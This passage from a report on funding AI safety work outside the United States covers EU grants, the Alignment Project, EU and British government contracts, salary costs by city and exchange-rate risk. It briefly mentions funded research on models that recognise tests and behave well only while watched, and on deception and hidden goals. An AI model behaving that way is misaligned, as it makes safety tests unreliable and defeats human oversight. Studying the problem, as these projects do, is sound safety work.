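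The ERC adds a flat 25% of most direct costs to cover indirect costs, compared with the 10% Coefficient gives universities. Recipients file scientific and financial reports during the grant, and the EU can audit them afterwards.

Some European Research Council (ERC) grants pay for research close to AI safety. Zeynep Akata won a Starting Grant in Tübingen for DEXIM, a project on AI systems that can explain their decisions. Nils Jansen won one at Radboud University in the Netherlands for DEUCE, which combines machine learning with mathematical verification so that systems act safely when they have incomplete information. Each grant is worth about €1.5 million. The methods may be useful to people working on AI systems that evade human control, though neither project is mainly about that problem.

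In 2026, the philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $1.58 million for the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, which is close to a full Starting Grant from the European Research Council (ERC). SFF's whole round took six to eight months. The group can also apply to the ERC because it is part of Charles University. Applying would be much harder for most independent nonprofits.

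### Joining a Horizon Europe consortium

Small nonprofits have a more realistic chance of funding from Horizon Europe, the EU's main research program. Most of its collaborative grants go to consortia of at least three organizations from three different EU or associated countries, with at least one organization based in the EU. Canadian organizations can also join many of these consortia as funded partners. The European Commission sets the topics, and a consortium typically asks for several million euros.

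About one in six proposals won funding in the program's first years, and popular AI topics can be more competitive. The coordinator, usually a university or research institute, handles most of the paperwork and undergoes any check of financial capacity, so a small partner can take part with modest reserves.

Suppose the six-person policy group from the worked example joins a consortium to study how companies report AI accidents. Finding partners and writing the proposal takes three months. The Commission aims to announce results five months after the deadline and sign the agreement within another three. If the advance arrives a month later, a year has passed since the partners first talked. The group started with enough money for six months, so the grant would come too late to prevent a shortfall.

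The group's share is €300,000 over three years, made up of €240,000 for direct costs and €60,000 from the 25% flat rate for overhead. In the earlier example, each euro of direct work needed about 50 cents of support, so the actual overhead would be €120,000. The group has to find the other €60,000 elsewhere, which is €20,000 a year.

A group that spends evenly and receives half of its grant in advance can still run short of cash. The Commission keeps 5% of the grant in a guarantee fund until the end and pays no more than 90% before the final report. Partners have 60 days to report after each 18-month period, and the Commission then has 90 days to pay.

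| Project month | Event | Received so far | Spent so far | Balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Advance arrives | €135,000 | €0 | €135,000 |
| 18 | First reporting period ends | €135,000 | €150,000 | −€15,000 |
| 23 | Just before the second payment | €135,000 | €191,667 | −€56,667 |
| 23 | Just after the second payment | €255,000 | €191,667 | €63,333 |
| 36 | Project ends | €255,000 | €300,000 | −€45,000 |
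| 41 | Final payment arrives | €300,000 | €300,000 | €0 |

The group needs nearly €57,000 of its own cash in month 23, which is more than its running costs for a month. It also waits five months after the project ends for the last €45,000. These figures assume no delays. The coordinator submits one report for the whole consortium, so if a university in another country sent its figures four months late, the group's shortfall would rise to €90,000.

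Staff have to record the days they work on the project. A partner that claims €430,000 or more also needs an auditor's certificate, but no partner in this group claims that much. The Commission can audit any partner up to two years after the final payment, and if it rejects some of the costs, the group has to repay money it has already spent.

A growing number of Horizon calls pay lump sums instead. The consortium then agrees a price for each part of the work and doesn't have to report actual costs. This saves a small nonprofit a lot of bookkeeping, but the Commission may withhold payment for an unfinished part even if the nonprofit has done its share.

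### ELSA and national programs

ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, is the best-known Horizon project with "safe AI" in its name. CISPA, a German cybersecurity research center, coordinates this network of universities, institutes and companies. The Commission extended the project by a year to August 2026, and ELSA planned to use the time to do research, work with the companies that had won its industry calls, and help put the EU's AI Act into effect. An extension lets partners finish their work but doesn't necessarily bring new money.

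ELSA organized its research around guarantees of robustness, machine learning that protects private data, and meaningful human oversight of automated decisions. A method for guaranteeing robustness might eventually help control a very capable AI system, but most of the applications ELSA chose were more familiar, such as health care, self-driving cars and cybersecurity.

National programs in Europe are broad. The Dutch government is paying about €19 million over ten years for the Hybrid Intelligence Centre, where several universities study how people and AI can work together. In 2025 Norway's research council chose a center for trustworthy AI, led by the University of Oslo, as one of six national AI centers.

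Canada has gone further toward funding alignment research. In 2024 it set aside 50 million Canadian dollars over five years for a national AI safety institute, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. Some research money reaches universities through CIFAR, a Canadian research organization. CIFAR funds projects by four Canadian researchers, including Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang of Alberta's AI institute, Amii, as part of the British-run Alignment Project, according to Amii (2026). Australia's AI Safety Institute has also contributed to the Alignment Project.

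In 2022, Singapore gave 50 million Singapore dollars to its Digital Trust Centre, which became the basis of its AI safety institute. The center's work ranges from testing AI models to showing people where AI-generated content came from. In its 2024 comparison, the Centre for Future Generations listed the funding of Japan's institute as unclear. These budgets are for government institutes, and an outside nonprofit may receive none of the money.

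In 2024 the IndiaAI Mission, a government program, selected eight projects on responsible AI, mostly at public universities and institutes. The projects covered subjects including biased algorithms, privacy and removing information from trained models. A group in Bengaluru working on catastrophic risk would have had trouble fitting its work to those themes.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Its public backers include UK AISI, two other British research funders, and the Canadian and Australian safety institutes. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and other private funders also backed it at launch. OpenAI, Microsoft and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund joined later. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports £12 million in new funding, for a total of £27 million.

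OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. UK AISI doesn't itemize the other contributions, so the taxpayer's share is unclear. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, administers OpenAI's money and that OpenAI promised not to influence the selection. This is better than having OpenAI choose its own critics. But if OpenAI left, the next round would have to replace a fifth of the money or fund fewer projects.

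The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a separate board then assessed the full proposals. The 60 winners make up at most 7.5% of applicants, a lower success rate than for ERC Starting Grants. But most rejected applicants had written only a short expression of interest, and about three in five of those who submitted a full proposal succeeded.

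The winners come from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Canada has at least three projects (the two at Amii and one at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit), and Germany has at least one. If the United States and Britain are both among the eight countries, and each remaining country has at least one project of its own, then at least eight of the 60 projects, or 13%, are outside the United States and Britain. The true share could be much higher. SFF's share for 2026 was 12% by place of work, but that is a share of money rather than projects, and the average size of Alignment Project grants may differ between countries.

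The average award is about £450,000 (roughly $600,000), slightly more than SFF's average. The German award will pay five researchers to work full-time for two years, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026). Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping will study whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them. A model that can tell might behave well in a test and badly afterwards, which would make safety tests unreliable. The team plans to publish its measurement tools and datasets, along with ways to reduce the problem.

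LawZero, a nonprofit, won funding from the Alignment Project, but few other nonprofits resemble it. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the world's most cited computer scientists, and a new nonprofit in Nairobi would struggle to present a comparable record. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, but this doesn't show that LawZero got special treatment, because UK AISI's rules covered conflicts of interest and gave the funding decision to a selection board.

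When the British government announced the winners, it expected to open a second round in the summer of 2026. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* gave applicants the same date. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later called a similar program in 2026 unlikely and directed readers to future "academic grant programs" instead, without giving a reason. A nonprofit that had planned its budget around the summer round would have had a few months at most to find other funding, and it may not be able to apply to the replacement programs if they are only for academics.

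### How much "trustworthy AI" money pays for work on catastrophic risk

The EU's 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI include human oversight and technical robustness, but also privacy, non-discrimination and environmental well-being. A researcher can therefore win a grant for trustworthy AI without considering catastrophic risk. Researchers who do care about it may also use the broader term because it fits the call for proposals. Adding up every grant with this label would greatly overstate the money for research on catastrophic risk, and would miss relevant work that researchers describe as learning theory or economics.

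Different organizations can describe the same award in different terms. Amii described Kong and Jiang's grants as support for "safer, trustworthy AI", while the program that funded them exists to reduce the risks from misaligned AI, meaning systems that act against people's intentions.

A better test is to ask what failure the researchers are trying to prevent. A project counts as direct work on catastrophic risk if it addresses AI systems that escape human control or help someone cause mass harm. Work that could help with this, but mainly has another purpose, belongs in a separate category. Applied to some of the awards above, the test gives these results:

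| Award | Failure it addresses | Work on catastrophic risk? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ELLIS Institute | Models that behave differently during tests | Direct |
| LawZero | Deception and hidden goals | Direct |
| DEUCE | Unsafe decisions under uncertainty | Possibly useful |
| DEXIM | Decisions people can't understand | Possibly useful |
| ELSA | Insecure or unreliable AI in ordinary use | Mostly possibly useful |
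| IndiaAI's eight projects | Bias, loss of privacy and similar harms | Little or none |

Reasonable people could classify some of these differently. To estimate the AI safety share of all EU grants, two readers could separately classify a random sample of project summaries and report how often they disagreed. They should also read the papers each grant produced, since applicants often write summaries to please the people who wrote the call for proposals. Nobody seems to have published such a count, so any percentage for Horizon Europe would be a guess.

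Existing research from other fields can also be relabelled as safety work. The Alignment Project looked for people from other fields, and one of its awards pays Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford to develop a more predictable method of training AI, which Silverstein had already helped invent. The grant might redirect her work toward safety, for example toward testing whether the method can steer a model away from misaligned behavior, or it might mostly pay for research she would have done anyway. UK AISI's *Grants* page describes an earlier program, the Challenge Fund, that asked applicants for research that wouldn't happen without its money. Comparing a researcher's papers from before and after a grant would be one way to check whether it changed their work.

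### Speed, freedom and prestige

Public funding can be fairly quick. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025), UK AISI planned to decide on grants eight to ten weeks after the first deadline. It announced the winners three months after the planned decision date, though they may have heard earlier. Philanthropy can be quicker and simpler. The Astralis Foundation promises a decision within eight weeks in *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, its 2026 call for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. It says the first application should take under an hour.

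| Program | Amount | Wait for a decision | Who chooses the subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERC Starting Grant | Up to €1.5M | About 11 months | The researcher |
| Horizon Europe | Often several million euros, shared | About 5 months, plus 3 to sign | Mainly the Commission |
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1M | 8 to 10 weeks planned | The researcher, within UK AISI's priorities |
| Astralis call | Mostly $100,000 to $2M | Up to 8 weeks | The applicant, within Astralis's theme |

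Quick decisions can cause trouble for recipients. UK AISI wanted projects to start within two weeks of signing, and one prospective applicant objected that this left no time to recruit researchers. An independent group that already has staff could start sooner than a professor who has to advertise a post, if it can afford to wait for the first payment.

The ERC gives researchers more freedom to choose their subject than most philanthropists do. But public research grants have to be spent on research, so they can rarely replace general support. UK AISI's grant agreement was normally non-negotiable and ended if the lead researcher moved to another university. It also gave the program a free license to use any intellectual property.

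Prestige is probably the strongest argument for public grants. An ERC award helps a scientist get a permanent job. British government backing may have made alignment look respectable to economists at Yale and MIT who now work on it with Alignment Project money. A competitive public grant could also help a policy group in Paris or Berlin reassure officials and older foundations that distrust Silicon Valley donors.

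The balance between public and private money can change quickly. When the Alignment Project started, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared the project's £15 million with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. Transformer, which gets most of its money from Open Philanthropy, saw the British program as a meaningful addition. In 2025, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient, committed $351 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. That category is much broader, but a tenth of the sum would roughly match the total of £27 million from the Alignment Project's many backers.

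## Government contracts and tenders

In October 2025, the British government hired SaferAI, a Paris nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, to review how UK AISI assesses risks. In February 2026, SaferAI's partners announced that the European Commission had chosen their team, which includes SaferAI, for three years of work on the EU's AI Act.

### What the buyer can ask for

A government that buys work under contract normally owns the results and can withhold payment for work that doesn't meet the specification. If a fixed-price job takes longer than expected, the supplier pays the extra cost.

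The Commission excludes bidders for reasons such as bankruptcy, unpaid taxes or fraud. It also checks whether bidders have the legal standing, money and skills to do the job, and may ask for accounts, CVs and references from similar projects. It scores the remaining bids on quality and price. For sensitive work, governments may require security clearance, which foreign staff can struggle to get.

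A turnover requirement alone can rule out a small group. If a buyer requires a yearly turnover of at least twice the contract's yearly value, bidders for a contract worth €600,000 a year need a turnover of €1.2 million, more than double the budget of the six-person group in the worked example. Partners in a consortium can often meet such requirements jointly.

As with many public research grants, the supplier may also need cash of its own to cover costs until the government pays.

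Unlike most project grants, a contract can cover all of the supplier's overhead. Competition limits how much overhead a bidder can charge for, but perhaps less than small groups fear. When Ireland bought advice on setting up a coordinating regulator for the AI Act, quality counted for 80% of the score and cost for 20%, according to the Publications Office of the EU's *Provision of Consultancy on Implementation plan to establish coordinating regulator/Authority*. If one bidder charges €150,000, including all its overhead, and a rival charges €125,000 by leaving out half of its overhead, a common formula gives the rival all 20 points for price and the first bidder 16.7. The first bidder could make up the 3.3-point difference with a slightly better proposal.

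### The AI Office's tender

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Act lets it monitor companies' compliance, evaluate their models and demand changes. In 2025 it looked for contractors to help, in a tender numbered EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the total value at €9.08 million. The forum post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* lists the value of each of the six lots:

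| Lot | Subject | Value | Known participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8M | FAR.AI (leader), SecureBio and SaferAI, with three subcontractors |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | €2M | |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8M | |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2M | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2M | Technopolis Group, with several partners |
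| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08M | |

The winners' announcements cover Lots 1 and 5. They don't identify who won Lots 2, 3 and 6, or who leads Lot 4.

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes similar tasks for the first five lots, though their scope varies. The contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and at what point the risk becomes unacceptable. They then build new tests, adapt existing public ones and write a standard procedure for assessing the results. On request, they carry out red-teaming, which means trying to make a model behave dangerously, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a harmful task. They also brief the AI Office regularly on new models and incidents.

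The new tests are private to the Commission, which makes sense because a company that saw them could train its model to pass. But this prevents contractors from publishing some of their best work or showing it to donors. Groups that already have a public test are in a better position. In Lot 1, SecureBio (2026) is supplying its existing Virology Capabilities Test as well as developing new tests. It had previously won a similar contract from the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

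FAR.AI, an AI safety research group in Berkeley, leads the Lot 1 consortium. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), SecureBio contributes knowledge of biological threats, and SaferAI contributes risk modeling. The subcontractors are GovAI, a British research center on AI policy; Nemesys Insights, which specializes in weapons threats; and Equistamp, which builds evaluations.

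SaferAI is the only one of the three full members based in the EU, so European public money is helping to pay for American nonprofits, the reverse of the usual direction of funding in this field. FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, is also the regrantor who gave SaferAI $100,000 in 2025. The two groups may have become partners because their skills fit, but a group in Warsaw or Bengaluru that Gleave did not know would have been less likely to be invited.

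Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, leads the sociotechnical work. Its collaborators include TNO, a large Dutch research organization; Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit that examines algorithms for bias; and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028.

Proposals were due by 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025), and FAR.AI announced its win more than five months later. The Commission takes about as long to decide on a Horizon Europe grant, so money from a tender is no more likely than a grant to arrive in time for a group that is running out of funds.

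Groups outside the EU may also be able to take part. Asked about eligibility, the forum poster said that it depended on the country and that the access rules didn't apply to subcontractors. Subcontractors would still have to pass checks for sanctions and grounds for exclusion. His answer relied partly on an AI-generated summary of the tender, so a group in Nairobi, for example, should read the specifications of any future tender before spending time on a bid.

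### What Lot 1 is worth to SaferAI

At its advertised value, Lot 1 would bring the whole consortium €600,000 a year. The actual price may be lower, since bidders compete partly on cost, and some of the payment may depend on how many red-teaming exercises the AI Office requests. The consortium's announcements don't explain how the six organizations divide the money.

The table shows three possible divisions and compares SaferAI's share with the €425,000 that the six-person group in the worked example spends each year on salaries and social contributions. SaferAI's own payroll may be quite different.

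| Division of the €1.8M | SaferAI's total | Per year | Share of a €425,000 payroll |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares for all six organizations | €300,000 | €100,000 | 24% |
| 20% for subcontractors, the rest equally among the three members | €480,000 | €160,000 | 38% |
| 50% for FAR.AI, 20% for subcontractors, the rest equally for SecureBio and SaferAI | €270,000 | €90,000 | 21% |

If the shares were equal, SaferAI would receive about as much over three years as SFF recommended for it in 2025 alone. A researcher with a €55,000 salary costs the hypothetical group about €103,000 a year, including social contributions and a share of overhead. So €100,000 would support roughly one person, and only if SaferAI spent none of its share on workshops, computing or outside experts.

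The contract could still be worth more to SaferAI than the money alone. Three years of fairly predictable income makes it easier to hire permanent staff, and SaferAI now has an important reference for its next bid.

### British contracts

SaferAI's British contract was worth £63,542.92, or about €73,000, which would cover the six-person group's costs for around seven weeks. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which UK AISI belongs to, awarded it without competition. DSIT's award notice, *Justification* (2025), gives the reason as an "absence of competition for technical reasons", which means the department thought only SaferAI could do the job.

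Such awards suit small groups because they don't have to spend weeks on a bid they will probably lose. But an official has to know the group and be able to defend the choice. This favors people who already meet officials at conferences and workshops, much as regranting favors people who already know regrantors.

The Montreal institute Mila received a much bigger contract in the same way, worth £720,000 for ten and a half months of work on the International AI Safety Report, a review, supported by many governments, of the evidence on AI risks. DSIT explained in *International Resource* (2025) that it had appointed Yoshua Bengio to chair the report, and that the writers needed to be accountable to him through his own institute. A notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement website, records an earlier contract with Mila in August 2024, also awarded without competition.

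Mila presumably spent most of the £720,000 on the report's writers, designers and proofreaders, since the department wanted an organization that could hire and pay them. Few other groups could expect a similar award, because it depended on Bengio's appointment.

The largest British contract, worth £5 million, went to Rethink Priorities UK, a research nonprofit registered outside London, in Eastbourne. It won the contract in July 2025 to help UK AISI study what AI models can do in cyberattacks and how well they can act on their own. According to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), Rethink Priorities UK beat 17 other bidders, and the contract was worth twice the initial estimate of £2.5 million. Quality made up 70% of the score, price 20% and social value 10%.

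Governments also pay contractors to manage funds. Stotles' *AISI Evaluation Sourcing Fund Administration* lists a £2.3 million contract for Smarter Society to administer a fund that UK AISI uses to obtain tests of dangerous capabilities from outside groups. A small laboratory could work for the British government through this fund without bidding for a large contract.

### Do safety groups lose because they are inexperienced?

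A forum post argues that AI safety groups miss out on EU contracts because they don't apply. It reports that AI tenders worth millions routinely go to the same consultants, who know little about the issues but "win by default" because they understand the paperwork. The post advises groups with fewer than 15 people to find a partner and says that every bidder needs at least one significant past project.

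He works for Tendery.ai, which helps organizations bid for public contracts. He offered his help for free here, but his employer still benefits if more AI safety groups bid and some later become paying customers. He lists no tenders and gives no figures on who applied for them, so readers can't check his claim.

Later results count against the strongest version of the claim. He wrote the post in July 2025, and the following winter a consortium made up largely of AI safety groups won Lot 1. Rethink Priorities had already won its British contract against many competitors. Nonprofits can evidently handle the paperwork, at least with enough staff and the right partners.

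Consultancies win some of this work. KPMG got the €60,000 Irish contract, but the job was to plan a new public authority, and KPMG may well have been the best choice. Technopolis had already helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose AI, so it knew the customer. Its lot also covers discrimination, freedom of speech and health, which most groups concerned with catastrophic risk don't study. Neither case shows that a better-qualified safety group lost through inexperience, since we would need to know which groups applied and how the evaluators scored them.

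Cost is another reason small groups might not apply. Suppose a bid takes 30 days of a researcher's time, which costs the six-person group about €9,400. If it wins one bid in five, it spends €47,000 on bids for each contract. If it wins one in 18, the average bidder's chance of winning the Rethink Priorities contract, it spends €169,000. Spending that much could make sense for a £5 million contract but not for one worth €60,000. A consultancy that bids every month can reuse much of its text and spread the cost over many contracts.

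Training in how to bid would help some groups if it came early enough. The author's webinar for this tender was on 18 August, a week before the deadline, which was probably too late for anyone who still needed to find a partner.

### Advising a regulator and lobbying it

A policy group that works for the AI Office may also want to influence it. The group's staff could learn about enforcement plans before other lobbyists do, and they might hesitate to criticize an office that will decide on their next contract. SaferAI's British work raised a similar difficulty, because the department that contains UK AISI was paying for a review of UK AISI's methods.

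The Lot 1 contractors will also help set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If the thresholds are low, more models will count as risky and the AI Office may need more tests, which the same contractors could sell. The contractors may also believe that low thresholds are right, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether self-interest influenced them. An AI company could cite either possibility to challenge an unfavorable evaluation, particularly if SaferAI had already given it a poor rating.

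Consultancies have conflicts of interest too. Technopolis helped with the code of practice and is now designing tools to check whether companies comply with the Act, so it may be reluctant to report that part of the code doesn't work. A large consultancy may also have AI companies as clients.

Excluding everyone with an interest would leave the AI Office with few experts to choose from. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter reported that Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who helped draft the Act, warned in 2025 that national governments were short of money and losing technical staff to better-paying companies. The same newsletter covered an investigation by two campaign groups, which found that large technology companies had privileged access while experts were drafting the code. If the AI Office relied less on nonprofits, it might rely more on the companies it regulates.

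EU procurement rules let a buyer reject a bidder whose other interests could affect its work, and DSIT prepared a conflicts assessment before it hired Mila. Publishing such assessments would make them more useful. A contractor can also separate the staff who advise a regulator from those who lobby it, though this is hardly possible in a team of six. A group that small could more realistically disclose the contract whenever it comments on the AI Act and have someone outside the consortium check its proposed thresholds.

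### Whether contracts can replace grants

If SaferAI gets an equal share of Lot 1, that share would cover 18% of a €550,000 budget like the one in the worked example. Adding the whole British contract would raise this to 31%, but only for one year. To fund itself entirely through contracts, a group that size would need five or six shares like the Lot 1 share at once, and would have to replace each one as it ended.

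The market is also small. If all six lots last three years, the AI Office's tender is worth about €3 million a year, a little over half of what the Centre for Future Generations received in 2025. Dozens of organizations could share the tender money.

Contracts are most promising for groups that test models or assess risks, because governments need that work and can specify it fairly precisely. Governments are unlikely to pay groups such as CeSIA to lobby them for binding limits on AI, and a group that trains newcomers in São Paulo would first have to find an agency that wanted to buy courses. Even a testing group needs other money to develop its methods, because buyers look for suppliers that can already do the job. Philanthropists probably paid for much of the expertise that governments now buy from SaferAI and its partners.

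The European Commission announced in 2026 that it would launch a call to establish an EU capacity for evaluating AI models, which it expects to be operational in 2027. The organization that wins the call could become another customer for SaferAI and its partners if it buys tests from outside groups. But if it hires its own specialists, it could become a well-funded competitor when their present contract ends.

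## Salaries, living costs and how far a grant goes

A grant of $300,000 pays one experienced employee for about 17 months in San Francisco, or a senior researcher for more than six years in Bengaluru. This is the usual argument for funding AI safety work in cheaper countries, and it holds for staff who accept local pay. It is weaker for technical researchers who need a lot of computing power, and it fails if a group has to match Californian salaries.

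### From a grant to person-years

A person-year is one person working full-time for a year. The formula is:

person-years = grant ÷ (gross salary × (1 + employer charges) + other costs per head)

Gross salary is pay before the employee's taxes. Employer charges are the payroll taxes and social contributions that the employer pays on top of that salary. Other costs include a desk, software, accounting and travel. For the six-person group in the worked example, everything except pay came to €125,000 a year, or about $24,000 per person.

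The Berlin think tank interface offers a policy researcher €45,600 to €52,800 a year, according to its posting *Policy Researcher in AI Systems, Markets & Governance*. The midpoint is €49,200, or about $57,600. German employers pay roughly 21% on top of a salary that size, which brings the cost to $69,700. Other costs raise the total to $93,700, so $300,000 funds 3.2 person-years.

The job board Jobera lists a chief of staff role at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco at $140,000 to $190,000. GovAI's *Research Fellow* posting offers £84,000 to £103,500 in London. Charles University in Prague advertises 60,000 to 120,000 koruna a month for a role on a language-model project. *Senior Research Associate Position at DAKSH, Bengaluru* (Singh, 2025) lists pay of ₹1.6 million to ₹1.8 million a year. DAKSH is a nonprofit that works on court reform, so its pay is only a proxy for what an AI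 safety group would offer.

| City | Midpoint salary | In dollars | Employer charges | Other costs | Cost per person-year | Person-years from $300,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco | $165,000 | $165,000 | 7.65% | $34,000 | $211,600 | 1.4 |
| London | £93,750 | $125,600 | 14.2% | $24,000 | $167,500 | 1.8 |
| Berlin | €49,200 | $57,600 | 21% | $24,000 | $93,700 | 3.2 |
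| Prague | 1,080,000 koruna | $51,400 | 33.8% | $24,000 | $92,800 | 3.2 |
| Bengaluru | ₹1,700,000 | $18,900 | 12% | $24,000 | $45,200 | 6.6 |

Dollar amounts use rounded December 2025 exchange rates of $1.17 to the euro, $1.34 to the pound, and 21 koruna or 90 rupees to the dollar. British employers' payroll contributions are 15% of pay above £5,000. Indian employers typically pay 12% of basic salary into a retirement fund. The estimate here applies that rate to the whole salary, which probably overstates the cost a little. San Francisco's other costs include an assumed $10,000 for health insurance, which payroll contributions largely cover in Germany and the Czech Republic.

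The salary in Prague is 11% lower than in Berlin, but higher Czech charges cancel the difference. The salary in San Francisco is almost nine times the salary in Bengaluru, yet the grant buys only 4.7 times as many person-years in Bengaluru, because the other costs there are larger than the salary. The table makes the crude assumption that those costs are the same everywhere outside San Francisco. An office in Bengaluru costs less than one in London, but flights from Bengaluru to most AI conferences cost more.

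The jobs also differ. GovAI looks for people with several years' experience who can supervise others, so part of the gap between London and Berlin probably reflects seniority. The San Francisco job is in management, but $165,000 seems reasonable for a researcher too, since GovAI pays research fellows $134,500 to $170,000 in Washington and more in the Bay Area. In Bengaluru, an AI safety group might have to pay twice what DAKSH does, but it would still get 4.5 person-years, more than in any other city in the table.

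The Long-Term Future Fund estimated that $1 million pays for ten person-years of work, or three for $300,000, which is close to the result for Berlin and Prague. But the fund based this on stipends of around $100,000 a year for individuals, who usually pay their own taxes and may have no office. An organization in San Francisco that employs people gets about half as many person-years for the same money.

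### What shrinks the saving

Cloud providers and AI companies charge similar prices for computing worldwide, usually in dollars. The table shows how many person-years $300,000 buys if each researcher also needs $40,000 of computing a year, and how many it buys if a group pays everyone $165,000 but needs no extra computing. The $40,000 is a made-up figure; a policy researcher may need almost no computing, while someone who trains models could need far more.

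| City | Local pay | Local pay plus $40,000 of computing | San Francisco pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| London | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Berlin | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Prague | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Bengaluru | 6.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 |

Excluding computing costs, a grant goes 4.7 times as far in Bengaluru as in San Francisco. Including them reduces that to about three times. The advantage disappears if the Bengaluru organization matches San Francisco salaries. At those salaries, a grant goes slightly less far in Prague than in San Francisco, even though some Czech payroll contributions stop above a salary ceiling.

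Travel, like computing, is a larger expense relative to salaries where salaries are low. *ACS is hiring* (Kulveit, 2025) warned applicants to the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague to expect a lot of travel, mostly to conferences and research retreats. ILINA in Nairobi asked donors on Manifund for a $12,000 stipend for each junior research fellow, plus money for conferences and trips to work alongside other researchers. A $3,000 trip would cost a quarter of that stipend, but less than 2% of a $165,000 salary. ILINA could save money by sending fewer people, but its fellows would meet fewer of the researchers and funders who might help them later.

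In Western Europe, employer charges offset part of the saving on salaries. AI Safety Careers lists a chief of staff job at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab in Paris at €65,000 to €95,000. The midpoint, about $93,600, is 43% below the midpoint for the chief of staff job in San Francisco. French employers pay charges of roughly 42% on top of a salary that size. Including employer charges and American health insurance, the Paris job costs only 29% less.

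Some groups avoid employer charges by hiring contractors. The Secure AI Futures Lab in Delhi, for example, advertised a full-time contractor role with all-inclusive pay. Hiring contractors makes budgeting easier, but they generally have to arrange their own insurance and pension, so a fair contractor rate is higher than a fair salary. A foreign employer that wants to offer an employment contract may need an employer-of-record service, which formally employs the person for a fee.

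Competing offers to good technical researchers are the biggest threat to the saving. Kulveit advertised pay of $80,000 to $300,000 for jobs in Prague, London or the Bay Area. He didn't give separate ranges for the three cities, but even $80,000 is about 140,000 koruna a month. Charles University's language-model role pays at most 120,000 koruna a month, and the Czech Technical University in Prague offered machine-learning specialists up to 100,000. If each researcher is paid $80,000, a $300,000 grant in Prague funds 2.3 person-years instead of 3.2.

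Companies also push up pay. JobsRadar's *AI Engineer salaries in Berlin* gives a median of $104,760, 82% more than the midpoint at interface. Only 11 of the 93 job listings included pay, and engineers and policy researchers do different work, so this is weak evidence of the size of the gap. If a Berlin safety group had to pay that median, its grant would cover about two person-years.

Remote jobs make high salaries available outside the Bay Area and London. Manifund reports that the company running SFF's grant rounds offers engineers $250,000 to $350,000 to work remotely, with two to four weeks a year in the Bay Area. A strong engineer in Prague who can get such a job has little financial reason to accept Prague wages, though she may prefer a local organization's research or want to work with people in her own city.

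Universities have less freedom to compete on salary. mAI Alignment Lab's *Research Assistant Position E13 Bonn* advertises a job at a University of Bonn lab at grade E13 of the German public pay scale. The researcher will train models to split difficult tasks into easier ones that a small, trusted model can do. A donor could pay for a second post in Bonn fairly cheaply, but would find it much harder to raise the salary enough to keep someone from leaving for a company.

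### A dollar grant spent in euros

The euro rose from about $1.03 in January 2025 to about $1.17 by the end of June, and was still near that level at the start of 2026. A Berlin group that won $300,000 in January 2025 would have expected about €291,000, but would have received about €256,000 if it converted the money at the end of June.

The group lost €35,000, or 12% of its budget, even though the funder didn't cut the grant. A Berlin researcher costs about €80,000 a year, according to the first table, so the grant covered 3.2 person-years instead of 3.6, a loss of five months of one person's work. If the funder had paid half in January and half in June, and the group had converted each payment immediately, it would have lost about €17,000.

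The exchange rate can also move in a group's favor. The dollar rose from about 86 to 90 rupees during 2025, so a Bengaluru group with a dollar grant gained almost 5%. But the possibility of a gain won't easily reassure an employee on a two-year contract.

The simplest protection is to convert salary money as soon as it arrives and keep enough dollars for bills in dollars, such as computing. This doesn't protect grant payments due next year, but the group could ask the funder to fix those in euros, which moves the risk to an organization better able to bear it. A grantee that Coefficient pays in local currency should still check whether its agreement fixes the amount in that currency or in dollars, because if it's in dollars, the grantee bears the risk until the day of payment.

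A bank can also agree in advance to exchange a future payment at a set rate. This suits a signed grant with definite payment dates better than a pledge that depends on matching donations, because the group may have to complete the exchange even if the money never arrives.

### How organizations set pay

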